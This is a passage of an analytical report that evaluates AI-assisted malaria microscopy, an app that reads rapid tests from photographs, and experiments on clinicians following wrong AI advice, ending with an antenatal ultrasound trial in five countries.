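The better technician found 29 more infections than the other, and miLab found only seven more than the better technician. How much a laboratory would gain from the machine depends mostly on how well its own technicians detect infections, which many laboratories don't know.

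miLab missed six infections. By expert count, four of them had fewer than 200 parasites per µL, but the others had 1,080 and 12,760. The machine examines about 0.04 µL of blood, which at 12,760 per µL should contain around 500 parasites. Chance can't explain that miss. Addae and colleagues suggest a fault in the smear, parasites of unusual shape or an error by the algorithm, and a mislabelled sample is also possible. The user at the bench would have seen an ordinary negative result.

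All the tests took place in a university laboratory, to which couriers brought the blood within six hours. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the machine performs when clinic staff use it amid dust and power cuts. Only 38 of the patients were five or younger, the age group in which malaria kills most often.

miLab also underestimated the number of parasites. Its counts averaged about a quarter of the microscopists' counts, and only 31 of 59 were within a factor of four. Addae and colleagues consider this clinically tolerable, but the source they cite for the factor-of-four limit is a comparison of HIV viral load tests. A low count matters when it decides a referral. WHO treats infection of more than 10% of red cells as a sign of severe malaria and has special advice for patients above 4%. If miLab's counts were equally low in heavy infections, a patient with 10% of cells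 infected would get a reading below 3%. Some of the gap may come from the microscopists' method, which assumes 8,000 white cells in every microlitre. Until someone resolves this, a drowsy or convulsing child needs referral whatever the count.

### Comparing miLab with local microscopy and rapid tests

*AI-supported automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis* reports on a larger set of 2,201 samples from patients with fever in Ethiopia and Ghana. The reference standards were expert microscopy and quantitative PCR (qPCR), which also estimates the number of parasites. For *falciparum*, miLab's sensitivity was 96.3% against expert microscopy and 97.4% against qPCR when only infections above 200 parasites per µL were counted. For *vivax*, which was common only at the Ethiopian sites, the figures were 96.8% and 95.9%. Specificity against qPCR was 98.8% for *falciparum* and 97.8% for *vivax*. miLab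 was significantly more sensitive than the health centres' own microscopists.

An earlier study, *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax* (Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues, 2024), is the best source for a detailed comparison with rapid tests. It included 659 patients in Gondar, Ethiopia, and 991 in Ghana. University staff, or health centre staff who had been given a brief introduction, ran miLab on site. The table uses the counts from *Correction* (Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues, 2026), which fixed errors in the original.

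| Place and species | Test | Sensitivity above 200 per µL | Sensitivity above 20 per µL | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, *falciparum* | miLab | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| | Health centre microscopy | 83% | 78% | 99% |
| | Rapid test | 89% | 87% | 100% |
| Ghana, *falciparum* | miLab | 91% | 75% | 96% |
| | Expert microscopy | 84% | 65% | 98% |
| | Rapid test | 95% | 84% | 98% |
| Ethiopia, *vivax* | miLab | 97% | 94% | 98% |
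| | Health centre microscopy | 81% | 67% | 97% |
| | Rapid test | 91% | 77% | 98% |

In Ghana, the rapid test detected more infections than miLab and gave slightly fewer false positives. It was a newer, more sensitive product than the rapid test used in Ethiopia. In areas like Ghana's Ashanti region, these results don't justify sending a patient with fever from a village to a clinic just to check a good rapid test's result with miLab.

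The Ethiopian comparison leaves out a serious weakness of rapid tests. The most common kind detects HRP2, a protein that *falciparum* releases into the blood, and some strains have lost the gene for it. In Gondar, the parasites had lost the gene in 52 of the 150 *falciparum* infections that the researchers could check. The table excludes these infections from the rapid test's figures. If they were included and the test missed all of them, its sensitivity above 20 parasites per µL would fall from 87% to about 57%. miLab, which detects the parasite itself, found 51 of the 52. A community health worker in Gondar could use the rapid test correctly and still miss a large share of her cases. WHO recommends that countries change tests when more than 5% of parasites have lost the gene.

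The study may overstate miLab's accuracy because its operators already knew the microscopy and rapid-test results and because, in Ethiopia, the analysis counted an infection as found if miLab reported either species. Above 20 parasites per µL, miLab misidentified the species in 15 of 195 single-species infections and recognised only 5 of 18 mixed infections. A patient whose infection is misidentified still gets treatment, but possibly with a drug to which the parasite is resistant. The larger study reports a much lower rate of species errors. In Ethiopian patients infected with a single species, when miLab determined the species, it was right in 147 of 148 *falciparum* infections and 304 of 315 *vivax* infections.

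### Parasite density and the reference standard

A microscope can find only the parasites in the blood it scans. At 200 parasites per µL, miLab's 0.04 µL contains eight parasites on average. At 20, it contains 0.8. If the parasites are randomly spread, the chance of having at least one to find is:

1 − e^(−density × volume)

Even if the software recognises every parasite it photographs, a scan of 200,000 red cells has only a 55% chance of detecting an infection at 20 parasites per µL, compared with practically 100% at 200 per µL. Scanning 500,000 cells would raise the chance at 20 per µL to 86% but take longer.

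In Ghana, qPCR found 67 infections with between 20 and 200 parasites per µL. Of these, miLab detected 19 (28%), expert microscopy 8 (12%) and the rapid test 37 (55%), based on subtracting one column of reported counts from another. The rapid test doesn't need a whole parasite in the sample because it detects HRP2, a parasite protein that dissolves in the blood.

The sensitivity a study reports depends on how many low-density infections its reference standard can detect and whether the researchers count them. In Gondar, qPCR found parasite DNA in 495 of the 659 patients. miLab flagged 262 of these, a sensitivity of 53%. Among the 224 infections above 20 parasites per µL, it found 213, or 95%. Studies that use expert microscopy as the reference usually report high sensitivity as well, because they leave out infections that the experts can't see either.

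Both figures are correct. Where malaria is very common, many people carry a few parasites without being ill, so a patient with a trace of parasite DNA may have a fever caused by pneumonia. The 95% figure is therefore more relevant to treating that patient. For a programme that wants to eliminate malaria, the 53% figure matters more, because people with low-level infections can still pass them on.

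Addae and colleagues report that miLab's lowest positive reading in Kumasi was 9 parasites per µL, and treat this as its detection limit. A single detection could be due to chance, and doesn't show that the device can reliably detect infections at that density. The paper's formula also gives a higher reading, 25 parasites per µL, for just one parasite in 200,000 red cells.

### Octopi and other lighter machines

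Engineers at Stanford University have developed Octopi, a robotic microscope that runs on a battery or solar power. LabMedica's *AI-Powered Microscope Diagnoses Malaria in Blood Smears Within Minutes* (2026) reports that Octopi scans up to a million blood cells a minute and can detect 12 infected cells per µL with almost perfect specificity. A million red cells come from about 0.2 µL of blood, five times what miLab normally examines. At 12 infected cells per µL, that volume would contain two or three, so the claim is physically plausible. A companion tool, Inkwell, spreads the blood into an even film without electricity, which might reduce the slide problems that affected the EasyScan GO.

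The developers have tested the technology over nearly a decade in nine countries, according to LabMedica, and community health workers and doctors gave feedback at a training session in Liberia. The article does not give the sensitivity in patients, the number of patients or the reference standard, so its figures can't be compared with those for miLab. Biohub's *AI powers a better way to diagnose malaria* gives slightly more detail about Remoscope, which examines unstained blood. In more than 500 people in eastern Uganda, Remoscope performed nearly as well as ordinary microscopy, though the quality of ordinary microscopy can vary widely, as the technicians in Kumasi showed.

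### Photographs of rapid tests

A rapid test needs no scanner, but someone still has to read it. A faint line is easy to overlook, and blood in the window can hide a line. Automatic strip readers are not new. Oyet, Roh and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the Deki Reader™, an automated RDT reader*, tested a battery-operated one during a survey of children in Uganda. HealthPulse, an app from the American organisation Audere, reads the test from a phone photograph. It rejects photographs that are blurred or show several tests, prompts the user for another, and interprets the lines with an AI model.

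The largest set of results comes from 16 public health facilities in Benin, where more than 90% of malaria diagnoses rely on rapid tests. *The accuracy of recording malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) results* compared what health workers recorded for 35,720 tests with the readings of a trained panel that saw only photographs of the tests. The workers and the panel agreed on 94.3% of tests. In 5.0%, workers recorded a positive result and the panel read a negative one, and in 0.7% the reverse occurred. Agreement was highest for children under five (96.7%) and lowest for patients over 15 (91.6%).

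Both errors can harm patients. The 0.7% is about 250 people with a positive strip and a negative record, who may have gone home without treatment. The 5.0% is about 1,800 people with a negative strip and a positive record, who may have taken malaria drugs while the real cause of their fever went untreated. Poor eyesight or carelessness would not obviously produce seven times as many errors in one direction as in the other. Some workers may have recorded what they believed about the patient instead of what the strip showed. That would fit the earlier malaria studies in which staff treated patients despite a negative test. Others may have seen a faint line that the photograph didn't capture.

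These figures compare workers with experts, not with the AI. The researchers hid the AI's reading from the workers and the panel, according to *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting of malaria rapid diagnostic*, which describes the methods for Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda. Research assistants took the photographs. *Are malaria rapid diagnostic test results stable over time* reports that the app's accuracy was 96.8%.

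If 5.7% of workers' readings and 3.2% of the app's are wrong, and their errors are independent, the two would disagree on about 8.5% of tests. The worker would be wrong in about two-thirds of these disagreements, so a supervisor who always blamed the worker would do so unfairly about a third of the time. If instead the app failed only on strips that the worker also misread, the two would disagree on 2.5% of tests, and the worker would always be wrong. But both would be wrong on another 3.2%, more than 1,100 tests in a set as large as Benin's, and comparing their readings would not reveal these errors.

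A programme could use disagreements between worker and app for supervision by sending those photographs to a third reader and grouping the confirmed errors by worker. The worker would need to read each test before seeing the app's result. *Accuracy of recording and reporting of malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Nigeria* describes a study that recorded who performed each test, who wrote the result in the register, and whether the panel saw a faint line or blood in the window. With these records, a supervisor can tell whether a worker needs practice with faint lines, uses too much blood, or reads correctly but has a colleague who copies the results wrongly. The third reader would also need a random sample of the photographs on which worker and app agree.

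*Use of a health worker-targeted smartphone app to support quality malaria RDT* (Skjefte, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in Busia County, Kenya, in which community health volunteers and staff of private clinics used the HealthPulse app for about six months in 2021. The pilot tested whether the app was feasible and acceptable. Finding out whether its feedback makes volunteers more accurate would take a comparison with volunteers who don't get the feedback.

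No reader can correct a strip that gives a false result. If the parasites lack the HRP2 gene, or the worker used too little blood, the photograph shows a clear negative, and the worker, the app and the panel will all read it that way.

### Re-checking slides and stored images

Laboratories have long checked their microscopists by sending some of their slides to a reference laboratory. In *Performance of Local Light Microscopy and the ParaScreen Pan/Pf Rapid Diagnostic Test* (Endeshaw, Graves and colleagues, 2012), technicians at ten Ethiopian health centres tested almost 2,000 patients, and experts at a central laboratory later re-examined the slides. In the EasyScan GO study, an expert in Bangkok re-read 20% of each site's slides or 50 slides, whichever was more, without knowing the earlier results. She also graded the smears and stains, and the sites received a report. As the earlier arithmetic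 on audits showed, re-reading 50 slides per site is better at finding bad laboratories than individual missed cases.

Experts make mistakes too. In Kumasi, the first technician alone found 91 infections with no false positives. After the expert settled the disagreements, the combined result was 89 infections and four false positives. If the PCR was right, the expert overruled at least two correct positive readings and accepted four incorrect ones.

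Stored images make re-checking easier. Nobody has to ship glass slides, the stain doesn't fade, and several experts can read the same fields. Engineers can also test new software on the images. Das and colleagues ran an updated algorithm on those saved during their study, and its specificity and parasite counts were better than the first version's. They suggest that the machine could also serve as a second reader of slides that a person has read.

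The savings are largest when the expert looks only at the cells that the software has flagged, but re-checking then starts to repeat the machine's errors. Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites*, tested this kind of review in 2020 at two primary health centres in rural Sudan. miLab flagged 26 of 78 uninfected patients. Its operators, trained in an online course, reviewed the flagged cells and correctly rejected 23 of these 26, which raised specificity from 67% to 96%. But the machine had missed 10 of 112 infections, and the operators recovered none of them because they reviewed only positive results. They also rejected one true infection, so sensitivity fell slightly.

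To find missed cases, the expert has to search the fields that the software marked as clear, which takes much longer. Even then, she sees only the blood that the machine photographed. Ewnetu and colleagues had Noul's laboratory rescan 52 negative samples, examining 500,000 red cells in each instead of 200,000. qPCR had found parasites in 31 of the samples, and the larger scan found them in four of those 31. If the smear or stain was bad, every image will be bad too.

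Photographs of rapid tests are better suited to re-checking, because a sharp picture taken at the right time shows nearly everything the worker saw. An expert can read the picture in seconds without the AI's help.

Checking an automated microscope's results requires retesting the patients' blood. Researchers in Gondar and Sudan dried drops of blood on filter paper and later tested them by PCR. A programme could do the same for a random sample of patients who tested negative by its machine or its rapid tests, including those tested by community health workers. It would also need to measure parasite density, or the laboratory would report many trace infections as missed cases. The results would come too late for most of the patients sampled, so health workers would still have to tell every family with a negative test to come back, or go straight to the clinic, if the fever continued.

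## Experiments on how people respond to wrong AI advice

In several of the accuracy studies above, researchers hid the device's result from the person using it. This prevents the user's reaction from affecting the accuracy measurement, but it also means these studies can't show what users do when the result is wrong. Other experiments test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. So far, they have mostly tested doctors, radiographers and nurses.

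### Following wrong advice and refusing correct advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on a false alarm, as when a midwife refers a woman because the device reports a breech baby, although the midwife has just felt the baby's head low in the pelvis. In an error of omission, the user does nothing because the device raises no alarm, as when a woman tells the midwife about bleeding and the midwife doesn't act on it.

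A legal article, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to*, describes errors of omission by people reading mammograms with computer prompts. Some overlooked an abnormality that the computer had failed to mark. When a mammogram was ambiguous, some took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that they need not call the woman back.

Health workers can also make the opposite error to automation bias and reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. In the invented programme with 2% prevalence, five of every six red lights were false alarms, and a worker who hears about those wasted journeys may start to ignore red lights, including the correct ones. Any measure that simply makes workers more suspicious of the device will lead them to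 accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

### The mammography experiment

The best-known figures on automation bias come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

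| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist therefore gave the correct rating for two or three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and a very experienced one for five or six. Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without advice, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, plus any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) nonetheless describes the result as a fall in accuracy, as do many later papers.

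A wrong rating also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a similar simulation with trainee radiologists, treats categories 1 and 2 as equivalent, and does the same for 4 and 5, because the categories in each pair have the same implications for management. Some of the wrong ratings in the earlier experiment might have been harmless by that standard.

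In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this is far more than for systems in clinical use. A high error rate lets experimenters study responses to wrong advice with fewer readings. The 27 radiologists made 324 ratings with wrong advice in 1,080 readings. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong, it would have taken 16,200 readings to collect as many. The experimental conditions could distort the result in either direction. Readers who notice several errors may become more suspicious than they would be in practice, where a long run of correct results could make them careless. But nobody's health depended on these ratings, and a radiologist with a real patient might have looked harder.

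Because the AI was simulated, the researchers also chose which mammograms it got wrong. A real model's mistakes depend on its training data and the quality of the image, and may be easier or harder to spot. The experiment is good evidence that trained readers can follow wrong advice about an image they are looking at, but it doesn't show how often community health workers would follow wrong advice from a pocket device.

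### Experiments that include an unaided reading

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) compared people's diagnoses with and without AI advice, which the mammography experiment did not do. The researchers showed 21 pictures of children's eardrums to 259 people in Sweden, mostly trainee GPs and medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each picture as normal, acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same pictures in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that the AI's advice was right for 18 pictures and wrong for three.

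With the AI's advice, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three pictures with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%. Comparing only the answers given with right and wrong advice, as in the mammography experiment, would give a gap of 58 percentage points (83% against 25%). Relative to the unaided readings, accuracy was 16 points higher with right advice on 18 pictures and 16 points lower with wrong advice on the other three. The remaining 26 points of the gap existed before anyone saw the advice, because the three pictures were harder. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists may likewise overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, by an unknown amount.

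The individual decisions are still worrying. Participants initially classified the three pictures correctly 322 times, but they abandoned 174 of those answers (54%) after seeing the wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of another diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up correct decisions for wrong advice in only 6% of cases. The two figures are closer than they look, because the 174 abandoned answers were about 3% of all decisions in the eardrum experiment.

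Refusing correct advice was more common. Based on the published accuracy, participants gave a wrong final answer despite correct advice about 800 times. The paper's table of individual decisions gives 1,030, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, the advice would have improved average accuracy if it was right for more than about 50% to 60% of pictures, assuming people kept responding in the same way. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when the device makes users less accurate on the patients it gets wrong.

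The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three pictures fell from 56% to 36%, a loss at least as large as any other group's. They still scored higher than the students because their accuracy had been higher to begin with. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these doctors weren't misled, based on a ratio that compares how often people kept a correct answer with how often they gave it up.

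*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a real AI model and its actual errors. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 bone X-ray examinations in the experiment. Fifty-four radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers each looked at three examinations. They first answered alone, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, and finally saw its diagnosis and percentage confidence. Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, even though the model performed poorly. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and the radiographers' by about four.

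Those losses are based on only 53 answers from students and 39 from radiographers, and the paper reports no statistically significant effect of wrong advice. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone, which is a poor way to look for a fracture. Unaided, people did better on the examinations the model got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%), which may be a more useful finding. The invented eardrum advice was wrong on pictures that people also found hard, but a real model can fail on pictures that people find relatively easy. A user who can read the picture then has a fair chance of catching the mistake.

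Two smaller experiments examined false alarms and missed cases separately. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers reviewed brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service assessed 60 examinations, some containing cancers the AI had missed.

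| Task | Readers | Measure | Without AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrum pictures | Medical students | Correct diagnoses | 35% | 17% |
| | Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | Correct diagnoses | 56% | 36% |
| Bone X-rays | Students | Correct diagnoses | 59% | 49% |
| | Qualified radiographers | Correct diagnoses | 69% | 64% |
| Brain scans with a false alarm | Inexperienced | Scans rated clear | 63% | 23% |
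| | Very experienced | Scans rated clear | 63% | 63% |
| Mammograms with a missed cancer | Screening readers | Cancers detected (median) | 71% | 39% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false alarms completely, while professional screening readers missed far more cancers when the AI did not flag them. One possible explanation is that an expert can inspect the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss it, but has no marked spot to inspect when an alarm is missing. Each group in the brain-scan experiment contributed only 30 readings and the eye-tracking study had ten readers, so the contrast is at most suggestive. It is a concern for devices that show a green light, because expertise may protect least against a wrong all-clear, which is the hardest error to discover later.

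Such errors also occur outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

### Nurses, drug-shop staff and ASHAs

The largest test of nurses is *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians, came from a paid online panel whose members reported their own professions. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation,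 rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%, or 13% excluding people who ran out of time). They could clearly tell good advice from bad to some extent. They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. A programme that surveys its workers' trust in a device would learn little about how often they follow its mistakes.

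Although participants knew from the running feedback that more than half of the recommendations were wrong, 53 of the 68 still accepted a correct one for the seventeenth patient, after seeing many errors. Earlier, 28 had accepted the first wrong recommendation, which followed four correct ones in a row. The experiment had no condition in which participants worked without the AI, so some who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it by themselves.

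Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement and little on the AI. The dermatologists were specialists looking at skin images, while the nurses were judging diagnoses, a smaller part of most nurses' work.

Drug-shop dispensers in Tanzania have training closer to that of community health workers. In *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking* (2023), the developer Elsa Health and its partners gave them written cases and an AI's diagnosis. The dispensers relied on the AI's decision 25% of the time, even when it came without an explanation. That figure doesn't show how often they followed wrong advice, but it does suggest that people with limited training don't automatically defer to software.

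Research with India's ASHAs points the other way. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on training them in communication, summarises earlier work by Okolo and colleagues in which ASHAs knew little about AI and often regarded its output as infallible. It also describes an experiment in which ASHAs received a health chatbot's advice in different styles. They preferred advice told as a story, but in ambiguous situations the stories led them to rely on the advice uncritically. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) examines whether ASHAs respond differently to advice that sounds like a peer, a story or an authority. The wording of a result on a phone screen could matter in the same way, although a worker can't think through a gestational age from a blind sweep as they can a chatbot's advice.

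No experiment appears to have given community health workers or midwives deliberately wrong results from a diagnostic device. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) reviewed the literature for sonographers and also found no experiment that gave these specialists deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

### What might carry over to a village

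One reason to expect worse results from community health workers is that they have less training than any of the participants in these experiments. The students in the X-ray experiment changed their minds more often than the radiographers, and inexperienced readers of mammograms and brain scans followed wrong advice more than experts did. A community health worker using a blind-sweep device may not even see the image.

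A community health worker's position also makes it harder for her to disagree with the device. According to *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, earlier studies found that community health workers valued AI because it gave their advice more authority with patients. A worker who overrules the device gives up that authority and takes the blame if she is wrong. A mistaken specialist on the telephone could mislead her just as easily as the device. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

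All the imaging experiments asked people to judge a picture while knowing little or nothing about the patient. Every eardrum picture came with the same sentence about a boy with earache. A community health worker may know that a woman's last baby was premature, that she has been bleeding since Tuesday, or that she was visibly pregnant at a wedding four months ago. This evidence may be weaker than a radiologist's view of the image, but it doesn't come from the scan, so it is less likely to be wrong in the same cases as the device.

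She may not use that knowledge, however. The earlier malaria studies showed that clinic staff sometimes overrule a test, and that they are sometimes wrong to do so. Local knowledge could make a worker better at catching errors or more likely to trust her own mistaken judgments, so an experiment would have to measure both effects.

Elnaeem sees a similar uncertainty about live scanning. A sonographer who doubts a result can look again from another angle, which may protect her from wrong advice, but time pressure may make her more likely to accept what the software suggests. A community health worker is under the same time pressure but has little of that protection, because the same model would interpret a repeat sweep.

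### Recording a judgement first

The rule that users record their own reading first is meant to stop the AI's answer from influencing theirs. In both the eardrum and the X-ray experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice, and many still abandoned correct answers afterwards. The eardrum experiment is a weak test of the rule because people saw all 21 pictures before the advice appeared and may have forgotten their answers. Neither experiment compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice immediately, so the rule could reduce automation bias without preventing it, or it could have no effect on the final decision.

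It does create a record of when people change their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* went further and asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their ratings. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A supervisor could ask the same question to distinguish a worker who re-examined the patient from one who deferred to the AI.

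The worker needs an opinion, but it doesn't have to be about the image. She can read a rapid test before photographing it. Before a blind ultrasound sweep, she can write down the date of the woman's last period, any danger signs and whether she would refer her without a scan. With a chest X-ray, she can record only whether the patient has a cough, fever or weight loss.

That opinion may not stay independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of cases before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so other changes could explain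 the drop. Still, a programme that relies on first readings should periodically check whether the workers' own judgement is getting worse.

### Confidence figures and heat maps

According to RSNA, Dratsch proposed showing the software's confidence as one safeguard. This helps only if confidence is lower when the result is wrong. In the X-ray experiment, the model gave a correct diagnosis with 83.6% confidence and an incorrect one with 99.3%. The eardrum advice also came as probabilities, and people followed it when it was wrong. No experiment here compared groups given the same advice with and without the percentages, so the effect of displaying confidence is unknown.

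A confidence figure suits community health workers better than most remedies because using it requires no skill with images. But a worker can't do much with "83.6%". The software could more simply withhold a low-confidence result and tell her to refer the woman for a full scan. The display would then become another quality check and, like the others, would miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

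Heat maps require a user who can judge the image. A radiographer can see when a map wrongly highlights a normal part of the wrist, but a worker who doesn't know fetal anatomy can't tell whether a map on a fetal scan highlights the right area. The evidence is discouraging even for people who know the anatomy. In the X-ray experiment, the heat map lowered accuracy on abnormal examinations from 66% to 58%, before the model's diagnosis raised it to 72%. In the mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though the interface included a heat map. Sánchez warns that explanations computed after the fact only approximate what the model did, and can increase trust without making errors easier to recognise.

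*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes the experiment closest to pregnancy dating. Clinicians estimated gestational age from a picture of the fetal head, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. This design separates the effect of the estimate from that of the explanation. The paper stresses how much clinicians varied in their trust, reliance and performance. However, the participants could interpret a picture of a fetal head, so an explanation that helped them might mean nothing to a user with one day of training.

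### Training with seeded errors

General instruction about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In a chest X-ray experiment that Elnaeem cites, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

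Seeded errors are mistakes that a trainer inserts deliberately so that learners can practise catching them. The nurse experiment resembled training with seeded errors, since participants saw 11 errors and were told the correct answer after each patient. They still accepted half of the errors. Their trust declined over the session in one set of cases but not in the other. Every participant received feedback, so there was no comparison group to show whether they learned anything. Trust also fell in the X-ray experiment, by 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Lower trust is a poor goal in itself because it could lead people to reject correct results.

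A more promising approach is to teach users when the system is reliable, which *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists among possible remedies. A community health worker can learn that her device doesn't look for malformations, that it isn't meant for a 12-week pregnancy, and that bleeding requires referral whatever the light shows. She can apply this without interpreting an image. But practice can't teach her to catch an error that is visible only in the scan, such as a misjudged placenta, if she has no way of seeing it.

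Trainers could test these lessons with actors or written cases, so that no patient receives a false result. In some cases, the device would show a green light even though the patient had a danger sign. In others, it would show a red light that the worker should obey, or a result that conflicts with the date of the patient's last period. A programme with several hundred workers could randomly assign half of them to practise on cases with deliberate device errors, then test everyone on the same new cases three months later. It would need to count missed and needless referrals separately, because workers who had merely learned to distrust the device would miss few referrals but make many needless ones.

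## Trials and comparisons that follow patients to referral and outcome

The experiments that gave users wrong advice ended when the user accepted or rejected it. Studies that follow patients beyond that point measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a clinic with a new device finds more cases. The second is whether its staff refer patients correctly more often, sending those who need a hospital and keeping the others at home. The third is whether more of the referred patients complete the referral by reaching the hospital and getting the examination or treatment there. The fourth is whether fewer patients die or suffer complications.

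Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A midwife could detect twice as many low placentas, but if the district hospital has no blood for transfusions, the women may be no safer.

### Ultrasound without AI in five countries

The largest of these studies used ordinary ultrasound. *Routine antenatal ultrasound in low- and middle-income countries* (Goldenberg, Nathan and colleagues, 2018) reports the First Look trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guatemala, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that researchers randomly assigned whole areas rather than individual women. Clinics in 28 areas gave standard antenatal care, while clinics in another 28 added two ultrasound scans and referred women with complications. The trial covered about 47,000 births over 24 months.

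*Including ultrasound scans in antenatal care in low-resource settings* (Swanson, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the scanning was done by nurses, midwives, medical officers, and clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without a doctor's full training. None had used ultrasound before. They took a two-week course, two-thirds of it hands-on, and then practised for 12 weeks while experts reviewed every scan. During that practice period, reviewers agreed with the trainees' diagnoses in 99.4% of 3,801 examinations, according to Dima Health's *Evaluation of Focused Obstetric Ultrasound Examinations by Health Care Personnel*.

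That figure probably overstates how well the trainees did. The reviewers saw only the images each trainee had saved, including one of the trainee's own worksheet with the conclusion written on it. When pairs of reviewers rated the same 100 examinations, they often disagreed about whether the work was acceptable (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Still, Goldenberg and colleagues report that users found twins, low placentas and abnormal positions about as often as expected, so they can't have missed most of them.

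In the areas with ultrasound, 78% of women had at least one scan. The users referred 9% of the women they scanned, and 71% of the women referred attended. Ultrasound did not increase the number of women who came for antenatal care. Women with complicated pregnancies were no more likely to give birth in a hospital (risk ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.20). The main outcome combined maternal deaths, near-fatal maternal complications, stillbirths and newborn deaths. It was 9% more common in the areas with ultrasound, but the confidence interval ran from 3% less common to 23% more common, so chance could explain the difference.

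A trial can miss a real benefit if few women could gain from it. Here, about 5% of women in the ultrasound areas completed a referral (78% × 9.3% × 71%). If these women had three times the average risk of a bad outcome and hospital care halved that risk, bad outcomes in these areas would fall by about 8%. The trial's interval excludes a fall of more than 3%, so the referrals probably reduced bad outcomes by less than 8%.

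Swanson and colleagues explain that the project also gave ultrasound machines and training to the referral hospitals, which served women from both groups. This limits what the result means, because the trial tested scanning in clinics only where the referral hospitals had also been somewhat improved. Any benefit from improving the hospitals would have reached both groups, so the comparison could not show it.

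### Why better detection changed so little

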